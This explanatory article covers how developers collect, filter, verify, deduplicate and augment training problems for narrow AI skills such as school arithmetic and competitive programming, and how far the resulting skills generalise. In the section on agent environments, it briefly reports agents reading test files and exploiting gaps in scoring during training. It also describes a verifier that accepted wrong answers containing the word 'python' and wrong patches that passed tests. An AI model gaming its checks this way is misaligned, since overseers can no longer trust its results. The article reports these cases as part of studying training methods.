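# Data augmentation and exhaustive problem collection for narrow AI skills, and how far the skills generalise

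## Training for one skill and the levels at which it can generalise

Developers can make an AI system very good at one kind of task by collecting every available problem of that kind, generating many more from them, and training the system on them all. How far the resulting skill extends beyond those problems is a separate matter, called generalisation. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, illustrated the difficulty of generalising in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He imagined two students who take up competitive programming, in which contestants write code to solve set puzzles. One wants to be the best, practises for 10,000 hours, works through all the problems, memorises the techniques and ends up among the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does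 very well. Patel expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever said today's models are like the first student, only more so, because developers try to get "every single competitive programming problem ever", add to the collection through data augmentation (altering existing examples or generating new ones modelled on them), and train on the result.

This is an analogy without measurements. Patel asked what the less practised student had been doing before those 100 hours, and Sutskever answered only that such people have the "it" factor. Patel also wondered whether training on general text gives a model the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice without dedicated training. The example therefore doesn't show that heavy practice makes a system narrow, but it gives good reason to ask why a model that becomes superhuman at programming contests would not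 become a better programmer in general. Patel saw two possible responses. Developers could keep widening the range of training tasks until it covers everything they want, or they could look for a way of training that makes practice at one task improve performance at others. Choosing between these requires knowing how far the benefits of practising one kind of problem extend, and "how far" can mean several things.

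### How a model trains

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Sutskever remarked that nobody has to think hard about what to include at this stage, since the answer is everything. Developers start choosing the data in the stages after pre-training.

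Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced a well-known set for this purpose, GSM8K, which has about 8,500 school arithmetic problems with worked solutions of two to eight steps. Hired workers wrote the problems, other workers solved them, and a problem was kept only if the two answers matched. One problem, reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), asks how many clips Natalia sold altogether if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. The worked solution halves 48 to get 24, then adds the two to get 72. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters so that each piece of this solution becomes more probable, given the problem and the text so far. A version of the language model GPT-3 with six billion parameters solved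 20.6% of new problems after fine-tuning on full solutions, but only 5.2% after fine-tuning to give the final answer without the intermediate steps.

Cobbe and colleagues split GSM8K into about 7,500 training problems and about 1,000 test problems, which they kept out of training. The test set became a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and receives a score for each, rather than imitating a written solution. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from a verifier, a program or rule that automatically checks whether an answer is right. For Natalia's clips, it only has to check that the final number is 72. (Cobbe and colleagues use "verifier" differently, for a second neural network that estimates whether a solution is correct.) *Learning to Self-Verify Makes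 Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes training as adjusting the parameters to maximise the expected reward over the model's own attempts.

A widely used algorithm, GRPO, does this by comparing several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model tries the Natalia problem eight times and reaches 72 twice. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong attempt gets about −0.6. The update makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from, so developers look for problems that the model solves some of the time.

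Many tasks require the model to do more than write an answer. An environment is a task set-up with a verifier in which a model can act and earn rewards. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a software project with a bug. The model can edit files and run code, and the verifier reruns the project's tests to check whether they pass. Some environments also produce their own problems. *RLVE* (2025) defines an environment as a question template, a program that generates problems to fill it, and a verifier. In its sorting example, the generator draws an array of numbers, the model must sort them, and a difficulty setting makes the array longer. The generator can produce unlimited problems, but they are all of one kind.

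### Five levels of success

A model trained on school arithmetic can succeed at any of five levels, each further from what it practised. The word problem about Natalia's clips can illustrate all of them.

1. The training problems themselves. The model meets the Natalia problem word for word and answers 72. Memorisation, which means producing right answers by recalling training examples, is enough for this.
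2. New problems of the same kind. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The model has never met Beth, and works out that each person gets six.
3. The same problems altered in wording, numbers or conditions. Natalia becomes Tomasz, the clips become stamps and 48 becomes 86, so the total is 129. Or the names and numbers stay put but buyers return six clips in May, and the answer is 66. A model that has only memorised 72 now fails.
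4. Other kinds of task in the same field. The model has to prove that whenever May's sales are exactly half of April's, the total is a multiple of three. (If May's sales are m, April's are 2m and the total is 3m.) This is still mathematics, but there is no number to compute, and a rule that compares the last number with 72 cannot mark it.
5. Other fields. Natalia's shop software records every May sale twice, and the model has to find the fault in the program.

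A model has a skill if it can solve new problems of a given kind. Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. For example, it would be transfer if practice at school arithmetic helped a model write a proof or fix a faulty program. In-domain tests use new problems of the kind the model trained on, and out-of-domain tests use a different kind.

The boundaries between these levels are partly a matter of convention. If the problem gives the total of 72 and asks for April's sales, one researcher might call it an altered problem and another a different kind of problem. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, has a separate category for cases where a model trains on simple instances of a template and is tested on harder ones. A harder instance here might have Natalia selling clips for twelve months, with a new rule for each month.

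The AI researcher François Chollet proposed an older and coarser scale in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). It runs from no generalisation, through local and broad, to extreme generalisation. Local generalisation means handling new examples from a known source, including ones altered in ways that someone anticipated, so it covers the problem about Beth's cookies and most altered versions of the one about Natalia's clips. Broad generalisation covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. Chollet's example is a robot that can enter a random kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

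A controlled experiment by Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, suggests that success at one level of generalisation need not bring success at the next. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In each puzzle, the model sees the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, along with an output, and must find two different inputs that produce it. The 50,000 training puzzles used 18 functions, and Pang and Wang held back six others for testing. The model's accuracy was about 90% on new puzzles with the unseen functions. It stayed above 80% when the puzzles required three to six inputs instead of two, but fell to 6% with functions that change the length of the string.

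The model's method also changed. On puzzles like those in training, it reasoned backwards through the function in about 85% of cases. On the three harder variants, it did so less than half the time and otherwise guessed whole strings of digits. Most of its failures were loops of guessing that ran until it reached the limit on answer length. Pang and Wang chose this model because the puzzles lay at the edge of its ability, so the 6% does not show how far a stronger model would fall. But the drop cannot be explained by the model failing to learn the original task or learning a trick that fooled the verifier, because it solved the original puzzles by sound reasoning.

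For school arithmetic the evidence is milder and more disputed. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues varied the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. Models stayed close to their original scores when only the names changed and lost more when the numbers did, which they took as a sign that the models of the time did not genuinely reason. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reports a re-evaluation of 20 models in which only eight showed a significant drop. It also warns that the altered problems use a different range of numbers, so some failures may be slips in arithmetic with large numbers, which it distinguishes from errors of reasoning. That distinction seems fair if the aim is to catch memorisation, but someone who only wants the right answer will care about both kinds of error.

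### What a benchmark score supports

Suppose a developer trains a model on every school arithmetic problem available and its score on the GSM8K test rises from 60% to 90%. At which level has it succeeded? Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give a precise answer for benchmarks in general. If a test has n problems x₁ to xₙ with correct answers y₁ to yₙ, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the measured error of a model f is

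(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

The goal is to estimate the expected error, which is the average of ℓ over all the problems that could have been drawn from the same source. The measured error is a good estimate if the test problems are independent of the model, they are drawn separately and at random from that source, and there are enough of them. Tests are usually large enough. For example, a model that solves 80% of all such problems will score within about 2.5 percentage points of 80% on 19 out of 20 tests of 1,000 problems.

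It is harder to keep the test independent of the training data. If the training data contains test problems or close copies of them, which is called contamination, a high score may show only that the model recalls those problems. This is a particular risk for a developer who collects every problem of a kind, because the collection may include the test problems.

If all three conditions hold, the score supports a conclusion about new problems from the same source, the second of the five levels. It cannot support a broader conclusion, because the test contains no proofs or faulty software, and no altered problems unless someone added them. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the step from one benchmark to others as a separate inference that needs its own evidence. For example, when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test of labelled photographs by following the original collection procedure, image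 recognition models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, though their ranking held.

Even good results on new problems from the same source can mislead, because the training and test sets can share a flaw. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of 449 papers, describes tests in which a model reads two sentences and judges whether the first implies or contradicts the second. The workers who wrote the sentences had left patterns in them. For instance, a negation in the second sentence often went with the label "contradiction". Models could therefore pick the right label from the second sentence alone. They did well on new problems from the same workers but poorly on other collections.

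Chollet separates situations that are new to the system from situations that are also new to its developers. The problem about Beth's cookies may be new to the model, but the developer knew that the test would consist of short arithmetic stories and prepared the model for exactly that. Chollet objects to scores on known tasks because unlimited training data lets developers "buy" skill, which hides how well the system generalises. Sutskever suspects that something similar happens, perhaps inadvertently, when developers want good results at release and take ideas for new training environments from the published tests.

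In a 2025 essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt illustrates the problem with two of his students, a weaker one who prepared well for the exam and a better one who did not. When models have been trained on much of the internet, an examiner cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or preparation. Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before the test. This makes the ranking fairer by evening out preparation, but the test still consists of the kind of problem the models were just trained on.

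## Collecting existing problems and checking their answers

Preparing a model for one kind of task starts with collecting problems, and much of the work is discarding them. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) describes a pool of mathematics problems that filtering reduced to 3.3 million, or 28.9% of its original size. Each step removes some problems and lets some bad ones through.

### Choosing the skill and finding sources

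The developer first needs a skill whose results a computer can check. *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) requires each mathematics problem to have a single right answer, such as a number or formula rather than a proof, and wording that does not let a model guess the answer. These requirements are reasonable for reinforcement learning, but they narrow the skill before training begins. They exclude the proof about Natalia's clips and any question in several parts. Competitive programming is easier to check, because a computer can run any program on test inputs and compare its output with the expected one.

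Contest archives are tidy but small. *PaCoRe* (2026) describes gathering every past problem available from the official archives of eleven mathematics competitions, which yielded about 8,400 problems. Only a few hundred of them passed the filters. Forums and school exams offer far more. NuminaMath, a widely used mathematics set, has roughly 860,000 problems, including about 275,000 from Chinese school exams. For programming, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, estimate that more than 100,000 problems have public statements and correct solutions, which gives a rough size for Sutskever's "every single competitive programming problem ever". That is more than anyone could practise, but far less than the text used in pre-training, which is one reason developers also generate problems.

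Public code repositories provide a different kind of problem. Programmers who fix a bug in a public project usually submit the change as a pull request, often with a test that shows the bug is gone. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how the makers of SWE-rebench, a public set of tasks, turn these pull requests into tasks. Their software starts with about 450,000 pull requests and keeps those that the project accepted, describe the problem well enough, and add or change tests. A language model writes installation instructions for each project, and the software runs the tests before and after the fix. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the fix, all the failing tests pass after it, and nothing that worked before breaks. This leaves 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the original pull requests.

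### Extracting statements and answers

Forum posts are not organised as pairs of questions and answers, so Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025), in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, used a language model to do most of the sorting. They started with 620,000 discussions from Art of Problem Solving, a site where people discuss competition mathematics. The model extracted 580,000 problems from the opening posts. Removing multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions and problems that made no sense on their own left 550,000, and removing close copies of benchmark problems left 540,000.

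The answers were harder to get. The model found a final answer in the discussion for 190,000 problems and none for 90,000. The other 260,000 were proof problems, which the model rewrote as questions with a definite answer. Moshkov and colleagues had stronger models write up to 32 solutions to each of the rewritten proofs and the problems without an answer, and took the most common result as correct. So nearly two-thirds of the collection relies on answers chosen by vote. If the models tend to make the same mistake on a problem, that mistake becomes the reference answer. Even so, a model trained on this data won a 2025 contest for AI systems, solving 34 of 50 unpublished problems.

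Answers written by people also need checking. Experts who spot-checked the PaCoRe data found wrong official solutions, statements that contradicted themselves and ambiguous wording. *HARP* (2024), a set built from 6,574 American contest problems, includes a problem with several listed solutions only if they all reach the same answer.

Albalak and colleagues began with 643,374 problems, mostly from NuminaMath, and kept 204,112. The largest group they removed was about 117,000 multiple-choice questions. A model that picks one of four options at random is right a quarter of the time, and reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. Many of these questions were good, so they had a language model rewrite them without the options. After further checks, this recovered 47,010 problems and brought the total to 251,122.

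### Attaching a verifier

In mathematics, a verifier that compares final answers rarely accepts a wrong answer but often rejects a right one, for instance when the model writes 0.5 and the reference answer is 1/2. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Common mathematics checkers, tested in four configurations, accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers mathematically identical to the reference, depending on the configuration.

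A language model can judge answers instead. It handles unusual notation better but tends to accept wrong answers. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives (right answers rejected) and no false positives (wrong answers accepted). A model judge produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

The verifier for programs is a set of tests, and its typical error is accepting a wrong program. The best tests are hard to obtain. Codeforces, a large contest site, does not fully display tests longer than about 400 characters, which are often the ones that catch bad programs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes how DeepMind dealt with this in CodeContests, a collection with 13,328 training problems. When each problem had about 12 tests, DeepMind's researchers picked 50 problems that a small model had apparently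 solved, read one solution to each, and found that 62% were wrong.

The researchers then made new tests by altering existing inputs, for example by raising or lowering a number or swapping characters. They ran 30 correct programs on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They also dropped problems whose tests were still too thin, but only from the validation and test sets. On the validation problems, which then had about 200 tests each, the share of wrong programs fell to 4%, and a further 42% were correct but too slow. The training problems were not filtered this way, so they may well be worse.

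Slow programs pass because random tests are seldom difficult. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tree, a branching network in which every point has one path back to the root. The task is to add up the lengths of all these paths. A naive program walks each path separately. In a random tree with 100,000 points, a path has at most a few dozen steps, so the program takes a few million steps and finishes in time. If the tree is a single long chain, the average path has 50,000 steps, so the program takes five billion and is too slow. A test writer has to think of the chain to include it. He and colleagues therefore have a language model describe plausible bad solutions, then write programs that generate inputs on which those solutions fail.

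DeepMind's extra tests were meant to reduce false positives, but they produced many false negatives. Wang and colleagues checked all 1.18 million of them and found that only 67.1% obeyed the rules of their problem. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) mentions inputs of zero where the problem promises a positive number, on which correct programs can behave differently from one another. Some problems also allow several right outputs, while the tests accept only one. Wang and colleagues ran real contest submissions through the tests and found that, for more than 4,000 of about 10,000 problems, the tests rejected nearly every correct program.

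Wang and colleagues replaced the tests. One model writes a program that generates inputs, and another writes a program that checks them against the limits stated in the problem and sends errors back for correction. Reinforcement learning with the new tests raised the share of medium-difficulty benchmark problems solved from 78.6% to 81.2%, with gains of about one point on easy and hard problems. These gains are small for fixing such a widespread fault, perhaps partly because tests that reject every answer waste computing time but don't teach the model anything wrong.

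### How verifier errors affect training

A false positive trains the model towards wrong answers. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a programming problem and only one is right, but weak tests also accept two wrong ones. Three attempts then score 1 and the other five score 0, so the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Under GRPO, all three accepted attempts get an advantage of about 1.3, so the update reinforces the two wrong programs as strongly as the right one.

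How much this matters depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong attempt and ρ⁻ the chance that it rejects a right one. If errors strike at random, a right attempt earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the difference that drives learning is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

With both error rates at 40%, J is 0.2, so the signal is weak but still favours correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Flipped rewards harm other models more, and one collapsed when 30% were flipped.

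Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more harmful. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, researchers made the verifier accept wrong responses that contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound verifier. Ordinary weak tests seem to fall between these cases. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, leaky tests raised the reward during training by about eight points but left accuracy on new problems practically unchanged.

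### Removing duplicates

Popular problems appear in many places, and a model that trains on twenty copies of one problem is likely to memorise it. The simplest fix is to delete exact copies, ignoring spaces, as DeepMind did for CodeContests, but this misses copies with small changes. A common alternative, MinHash, breaks each text into short overlapping pieces and compares compact fingerprints to estimate how many pieces two texts share. *SABER-Math* (2026) reports using MinHash to remove about 17,000 duplicates across three sources, keeping the copy from the most reliable source and leaving 283,000 problems.

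Neither method reliably catches a problem that someone has thoroughly reworded. To find these, developers use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. It is hard to decide how similar two problems must be to count as duplicates. Albalak and colleagues chose a strict cut-off and accepted that it would sometimes lump together unrelated short problems. They also counted the same problem with different numbers as a duplicate. That makes sense if the aim is a wide variety of problems, but it also removes variants that might teach a model to ignore the particular numbers.

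### Removing test problems

The usual defence against contamination is to search the training data for strings shared with the test. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* how easily rewording a problem defeats string matching. In a GSM8K test problem, Janet's ducks "lay 16 eggs per day". She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, earning $18. In the reworded version, the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day" and Janet "consumes three of them for her morning meal". The calculation is the same, but a search for ten shared words in a row finds no match. String matching also raises false alarms, since two unrelated multiple-choice questions can have identical lists of options.

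Yang and colleagues propose using embeddings to find the training problems closest to each test problem, then asking a strong language model whether the two problems in each pair are the same. Moshkov and colleagues used this kind of comparison to find the last 10,000 problems they removed. Albalak and colleagues used string matching instead, so reworded test problems may remain in Big-Math.

Such leftovers seem to be common. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for problems equivalent to benchmark problems but worded differently. They then ran several developers' published filters on the matches. No single filter removed more than 6.5%. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the matches for Codeforces problems and 0.6% for MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises.

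These figures depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues count any training problem that sets the same task as the test problem, or a more general one, as a duplicate. Every MBPP problem had at least one, including a problem that asks for a function to flatten a nested list. Most programming courses set that exercise, and removing every instance of it would remove part of the skill. For simple benchmarks, it may be impossible to separate practice from contamination. Some cases are clear, however. Spiesberger and colleagues also found at least 49.5% of a logic-puzzle test, word for word, in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3, which the model's developers have since corrected.

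Splitting problems by date avoids the need to recognise copies. In CodeContests, all the training data appeared online before the validation problems, which appeared before the test problems. DeepMind's researchers compared this with a random split by submitting one stored solution from each training problem to the validation problems. The stored solutions solved 4.1% of the validation problems under the random split and none under the split by date. Pre-training data must also predate the validation and test problems, so a developer who starts from someone else's model needs to know when that model's data ends.

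### Sorting by difficulty

GRPO learns only from problems that the model solves some of the time, so the last step is to measure how often it solves each one. Albalak and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, try every problem 64 times. It solved 29% of the problems in more than four-fifths of its attempts and 37% in fewer than one-fifth.

Developers of leading models look for similar information when they buy tasks. According to Barber and Denain, several of the people they consulted wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a true pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%, so a single round of testing would wrongly discard about a quarter of these problems. In a training group of eight attempts, the chance of a success is about 15%. Models therefore need many attempts to learn from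 very hard problems, even when the problems are sound.

A pass rate of zero can mean that the problem is too hard or that its listed answer is wrong. For sources whose answers they did not trust, Albalak and colleagues kept a problem only if Llama-3.1-8B or a much larger model reached the listed answer at least once. This removes many errors, but also some of the hardest valid problems, which a stronger model would need most. Barber and Denain mention the more expensive alternative of having a person solve the task without seeing the answer. Pass rates also go out of date as the model improves. One person told Barber and Denain that developers might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, by which point some tasks that started at zero have become learnable.

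### Tasks for software, terminal and search agents

Agents are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools. In July 2026 the company Prime Intellect released about 365,000 tasks for them: 198,000 in software engineering, 28,600 in using a computer through typed commands, and 137,600 in searching for information. According to its *Scaling Agentic RL*, the company gathered 23 existing sets and converted them to one format. A few are benchmarks, such as the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The largest software set, SWE-smith, consists of bugs deliberately inserted into working projects.

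Prime Intellect ran two checks on several of the software sets. The tests had to fail on the unchanged code and pass after the original programmer's fix, with up to ten retries to catch tests with inconsistent results. The share of tasks that remained after the clean-up varied widely.

| Task set | Tasks before | Tasks kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench-V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |
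| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |

Some tasks counted as solved before the agent had done anything. Others had broken installations or tests that needed a network connection. The total of 365,000 still includes all 32,079 tasks from SWE-rebench-V2, and other sets have not yet been checked, so the number of sound tasks is clearly smaller.

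Unlike a model that only writes an answer, an agent may find the tests that will check its work, because it works on the same simulated computer that later runs them. The original R2E-Gym tasks left the tests in a folder that the agent could read. Prime Intellect now withholds such files until scoring, but it reports that agents in its own training runs have exploited remaining gaps, and it plans to move scoring to a separate machine.

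Neither check detects tests that are too specific, because the original fix passes its own tests by definition. Tests written for one fix may require a specific error message or the name of an internal function, so an agent that repairs the bug in another way fails. Tests that pass the checks can also still be too lenient. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks sampled.

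### The trade in environments

Developers don't have enough public material for many of the skills they want, so they buy environments or build their own. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments. Nearly all were young, with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Barber and Denain add three other kinds of supplier: firms such as Mercor and Surge that used to sell mainly human-labelled data, AI developers' own teams, and software companies that probably help build environments around their own products.

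Mathematics and coding came first because their answers are easy to check. Coding is still in heavy demand, and office work, such as filing expenses, updating customer records or building a spreadsheet, is one of the main areas of growth. Suppliers often build a working copy of a website or program for the model to practise on. In a copy of Airbnb, the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on given dates, and a verifier checks the choice.

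A simple website copy costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds, according to Kourabi and Patel. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained one model on 24,667 coding tasks that it took from GitHub. Buying that many at the usual prices would cost about $5 million to $49 million. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in one year.

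Even so, a task can cost more to use than to buy. Mechanize, one of the suppliers, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so a cheap task with a faulty verifier can waste far more than it saves. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts to write tasks was easier than supervising them, and some worried that contractors were quietly handing the work to language models. One researcher at an AI developer said that many website copies were too buggy to be useful. Most suppliers keep their environments private and sell them under exclusive contracts, so outsiders can't run the kind of checks that removed four-fifths of SWE-rebench-V2.

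## Making new problems from old ones

A developer who has collected and cleaned every available problem can still make more by changing existing ones. If a change doesn't affect the correct answer, the developer can reuse it. Otherwise, someone has to work out a new answer, and getting it right is usually harder than writing the problem.

### Changes that keep the answer

Data augmentation is an old technique in image recognition. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after it is mirrored or a strip is cropped off one edge. The model gets different pixels with the same label, which makes it harder to succeed by remembering one particular picture.

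Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average loss over the training examples. This average has the same form as the measured error on a benchmark, except that the loss ℓ usually measures how far the model's output f(x) is from the right answer y, rather than being 1 or 0.

Augmented training replaces the loss on each example with the average loss over k transformed versions of it. If t₁ to tₖ are the transformations, one of which leaves the example alone, the loss on the first example becomes

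L₁ = (1/k) × [ℓ(f(t₁(x₁)), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(tₖ(x₁)), y₁)],

and for n examples, training minimises the average (1/n) × [L₁ + … + Lₙ]. In practice, developers often pick one transformation at random each time an example comes up, which gives the same average over a long run.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go entirely by playing against itself. The rules of Go are the same whichever way the board is turned, and they still hold if it is mirrored. Each position therefore has four orientations, each with a mirror image, and gives eight training examples. The network predicts both the winner and the best move. The winner is the same in all eight versions, but the move has to be rotated or reflected with the board. After a quarter turn clockwise, for example, a move in the top right corner becomes a move in the bottom right. So for moves, the formula needs t(y₁) in place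 of y₁.

Other games have fewer symmetries. *AlphaDDA*, which trains game-playing programs in a similar way, uses eight versions of each position in Othello but only two in Connect4. Discs in Connect4 fall to the bottom of the grid, so a position mirrored left to right is still legal, but one turned on its side would leave discs hanging in the air.

Data augmentation can also use non-visual transformations. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* describes AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that looks for fast ways to multiply matrices by playing a game in which each move adds one term to a sum. The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so swapping the last move of a finished game with any other move gives a second valid game to learn from.

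Developers can also use symmetry after training. *TacticAI*, a system that analyses corner kicks in football, runs its model on four versions of the pitch (the original, two mirror images and one flipped both ways) and averages the four predictions. This guarantees the same prediction for all four versions, whereas augmented training only makes it more likely. The method assumes complete symmetry. The pitch markings are symmetric, but most players favour one foot, so a corner from the left may not be an exact mirror image of one from the right.

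Augmentation does harm when the transformation changes the correct answer but not the label. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9 but keeps the label 6. If sixes and nines are equally common and are exact rotations of each other, a model trained on every digit both upright and upside down sees the same picture labelled 6 half the time and 9 the other half, so it can only guess between them. Without augmentation, it could have told them apart easily. Tilting each digit by a few degrees would have been safe, so a developer has to choose the size of a transformation as well as its type.

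### Eight versions of one word problem

Developers mostly use language models to rewrite problems, because language has no tidy set of symmetries like those of a Go board. The table shows eight methods applied to the problem in which Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May.

| Method | New version | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Natalia's sales came to 48 clips in April and half that number in May. What was her total? | 72 |
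| Several solutions | The same question with three worked solutions: 48 + 24, 48 × 1.5 and 3 × 24 | 72 |
| Reversing | Natalia sold x clips in April and half as many in May, 72 in all. What is x? | 48 |
| New numbers | Natalia sold 250 clips in April and half as many in May. How many did she sell in all? | 375 |
| Added condition | She also gave away one clip for every eight she sold. How many clips did she hand over? | 81 |
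| More steps | She charged $2 a clip and spent a third of her takings on materials. How much did she have left? | $96 |
| Code snippet as a seed | Starting from a few lines of code that read a shop's sales: write a function that returns the first month in which sales at least halved | A program, which returns May for these figures |
| Environment | The model has to look up the sales one month at a time, then submit the total | 72 |

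Most of these methods date from 2023 and 2024, when developers typically had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 write the new problems and solutions, then fine-tuned a smaller model on them. *MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used the first three methods to turn about 15,000 training problems from GSM8K and MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, into 395,000 examples: 155,000 extra solutions, 130,000 rewordings and 110,000 reversed questions.

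Yu and colleagues checked each rewording by having GPT-3.5 solve it, and kept it only if the result matched the original answer. The model solved 76.3% of the rewordings and 80.7% of the original problems, so probably only a few rewordings had changed the problem. The check also removes sound problems that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, which skews the collection towards easier ones.

The answer to a reversed question is already known, because it is a number from the original question. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (2023) reverses a question by replacing one of its numbers with x, stating the final answer and asking for x. This method fails when several values of x fit. For example, if the original question had asked how many full boxes of ten Natalia could pack, the answer would be seven, and any total from 70 to 79 would give that answer.

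Adding reversed questions seems to help a model more than adding examples of a kind it already has. Yu and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 solutions to GSM8K problems, then measured the effect of 20,000 more examples. More solutions raised its accuracy by 0.1 points, reworded questions by 0.4, and two styles of reversed question by 2.3 and 2.6. This is one small model on one benchmark, but the result fits the idea that reversing a question changes the reasoning it requires more than rewording does.

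A school problem can only be solved in so many ways, which limits the value of extra solutions. In *An Empirical Study of Data Ability Boundary in LLMs' Math Reasoning*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) had four models write 100 solutions each to every GSM8K training problem, in a mixture of text and code. They ran the code and kept the solutions that reached the right answer, an average of 392 per problem. Removing programs that differed only in the names of variables and functions left 12. When they trained a model on varying numbers of these, the gains slowed sharply after about nine solutions per problem. They suggest that this is about how many distinct solutions a problem has, but they support this with only one problem, for which they counted ten. Their automatic filter had left 43 solutions to that problem, so even the cleaned set contained many near-copies.

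### Making problems harder

In Evol-Instruct, introduced in *WizardLM* (2023), a language model rewrites a task in several rounds, each starting from the result of the last. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) lists four ways to make a task deeper: add a constraint, broaden or deepen the question, replace general concepts with specific ones, or require more steps of reasoning. With a separate instruction, the model writes a new and rarer task in the same field. In Natalia's problem, an added constraint might be the free clip for every eight sold. Replacing "clips" with "tortoiseshell hair clips" would make the problem more specific but no harder. The original instructions limited each rewrite to 10 to 20 extra words, so difficulty had to build up over several rounds.

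*WizardMath* (2023) adapted the method to mathematics and added rounds that make problems easier. GPT-4 rewrote the training problems of GSM8K and MATH in two rounds that made them easier and three that made them harder. This produced 448,000 distinct problems, of which the developers removed 30,000 as possible contamination. GPT-4 also wrote the solutions used for fine-tuning. Once a condition has been added to a problem, the original answer can't be used to check the new solution, so a problem that GPT-4 misunderstood could enter the training set with a wrong solution. *MuggleMath* (2023) similarly used a model to make five kinds of change at once, from new numbers to an added condition.

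Rewriting the same 15,000 problems repeatedly also tends to produce similar stories. To avoid this, Magicoder, a 2023 programming project, gave GPT-3.5 up to 15 lines of real code from public repositories and asked for a new programming problem inspired by them. The code only provides a theme, so a fragment that reads a shop's sales might lead to the task in the table, while one from a music player might lead to something quite different. The project made about 75,000 problems this way, with solutions also written by GPT-3.5.

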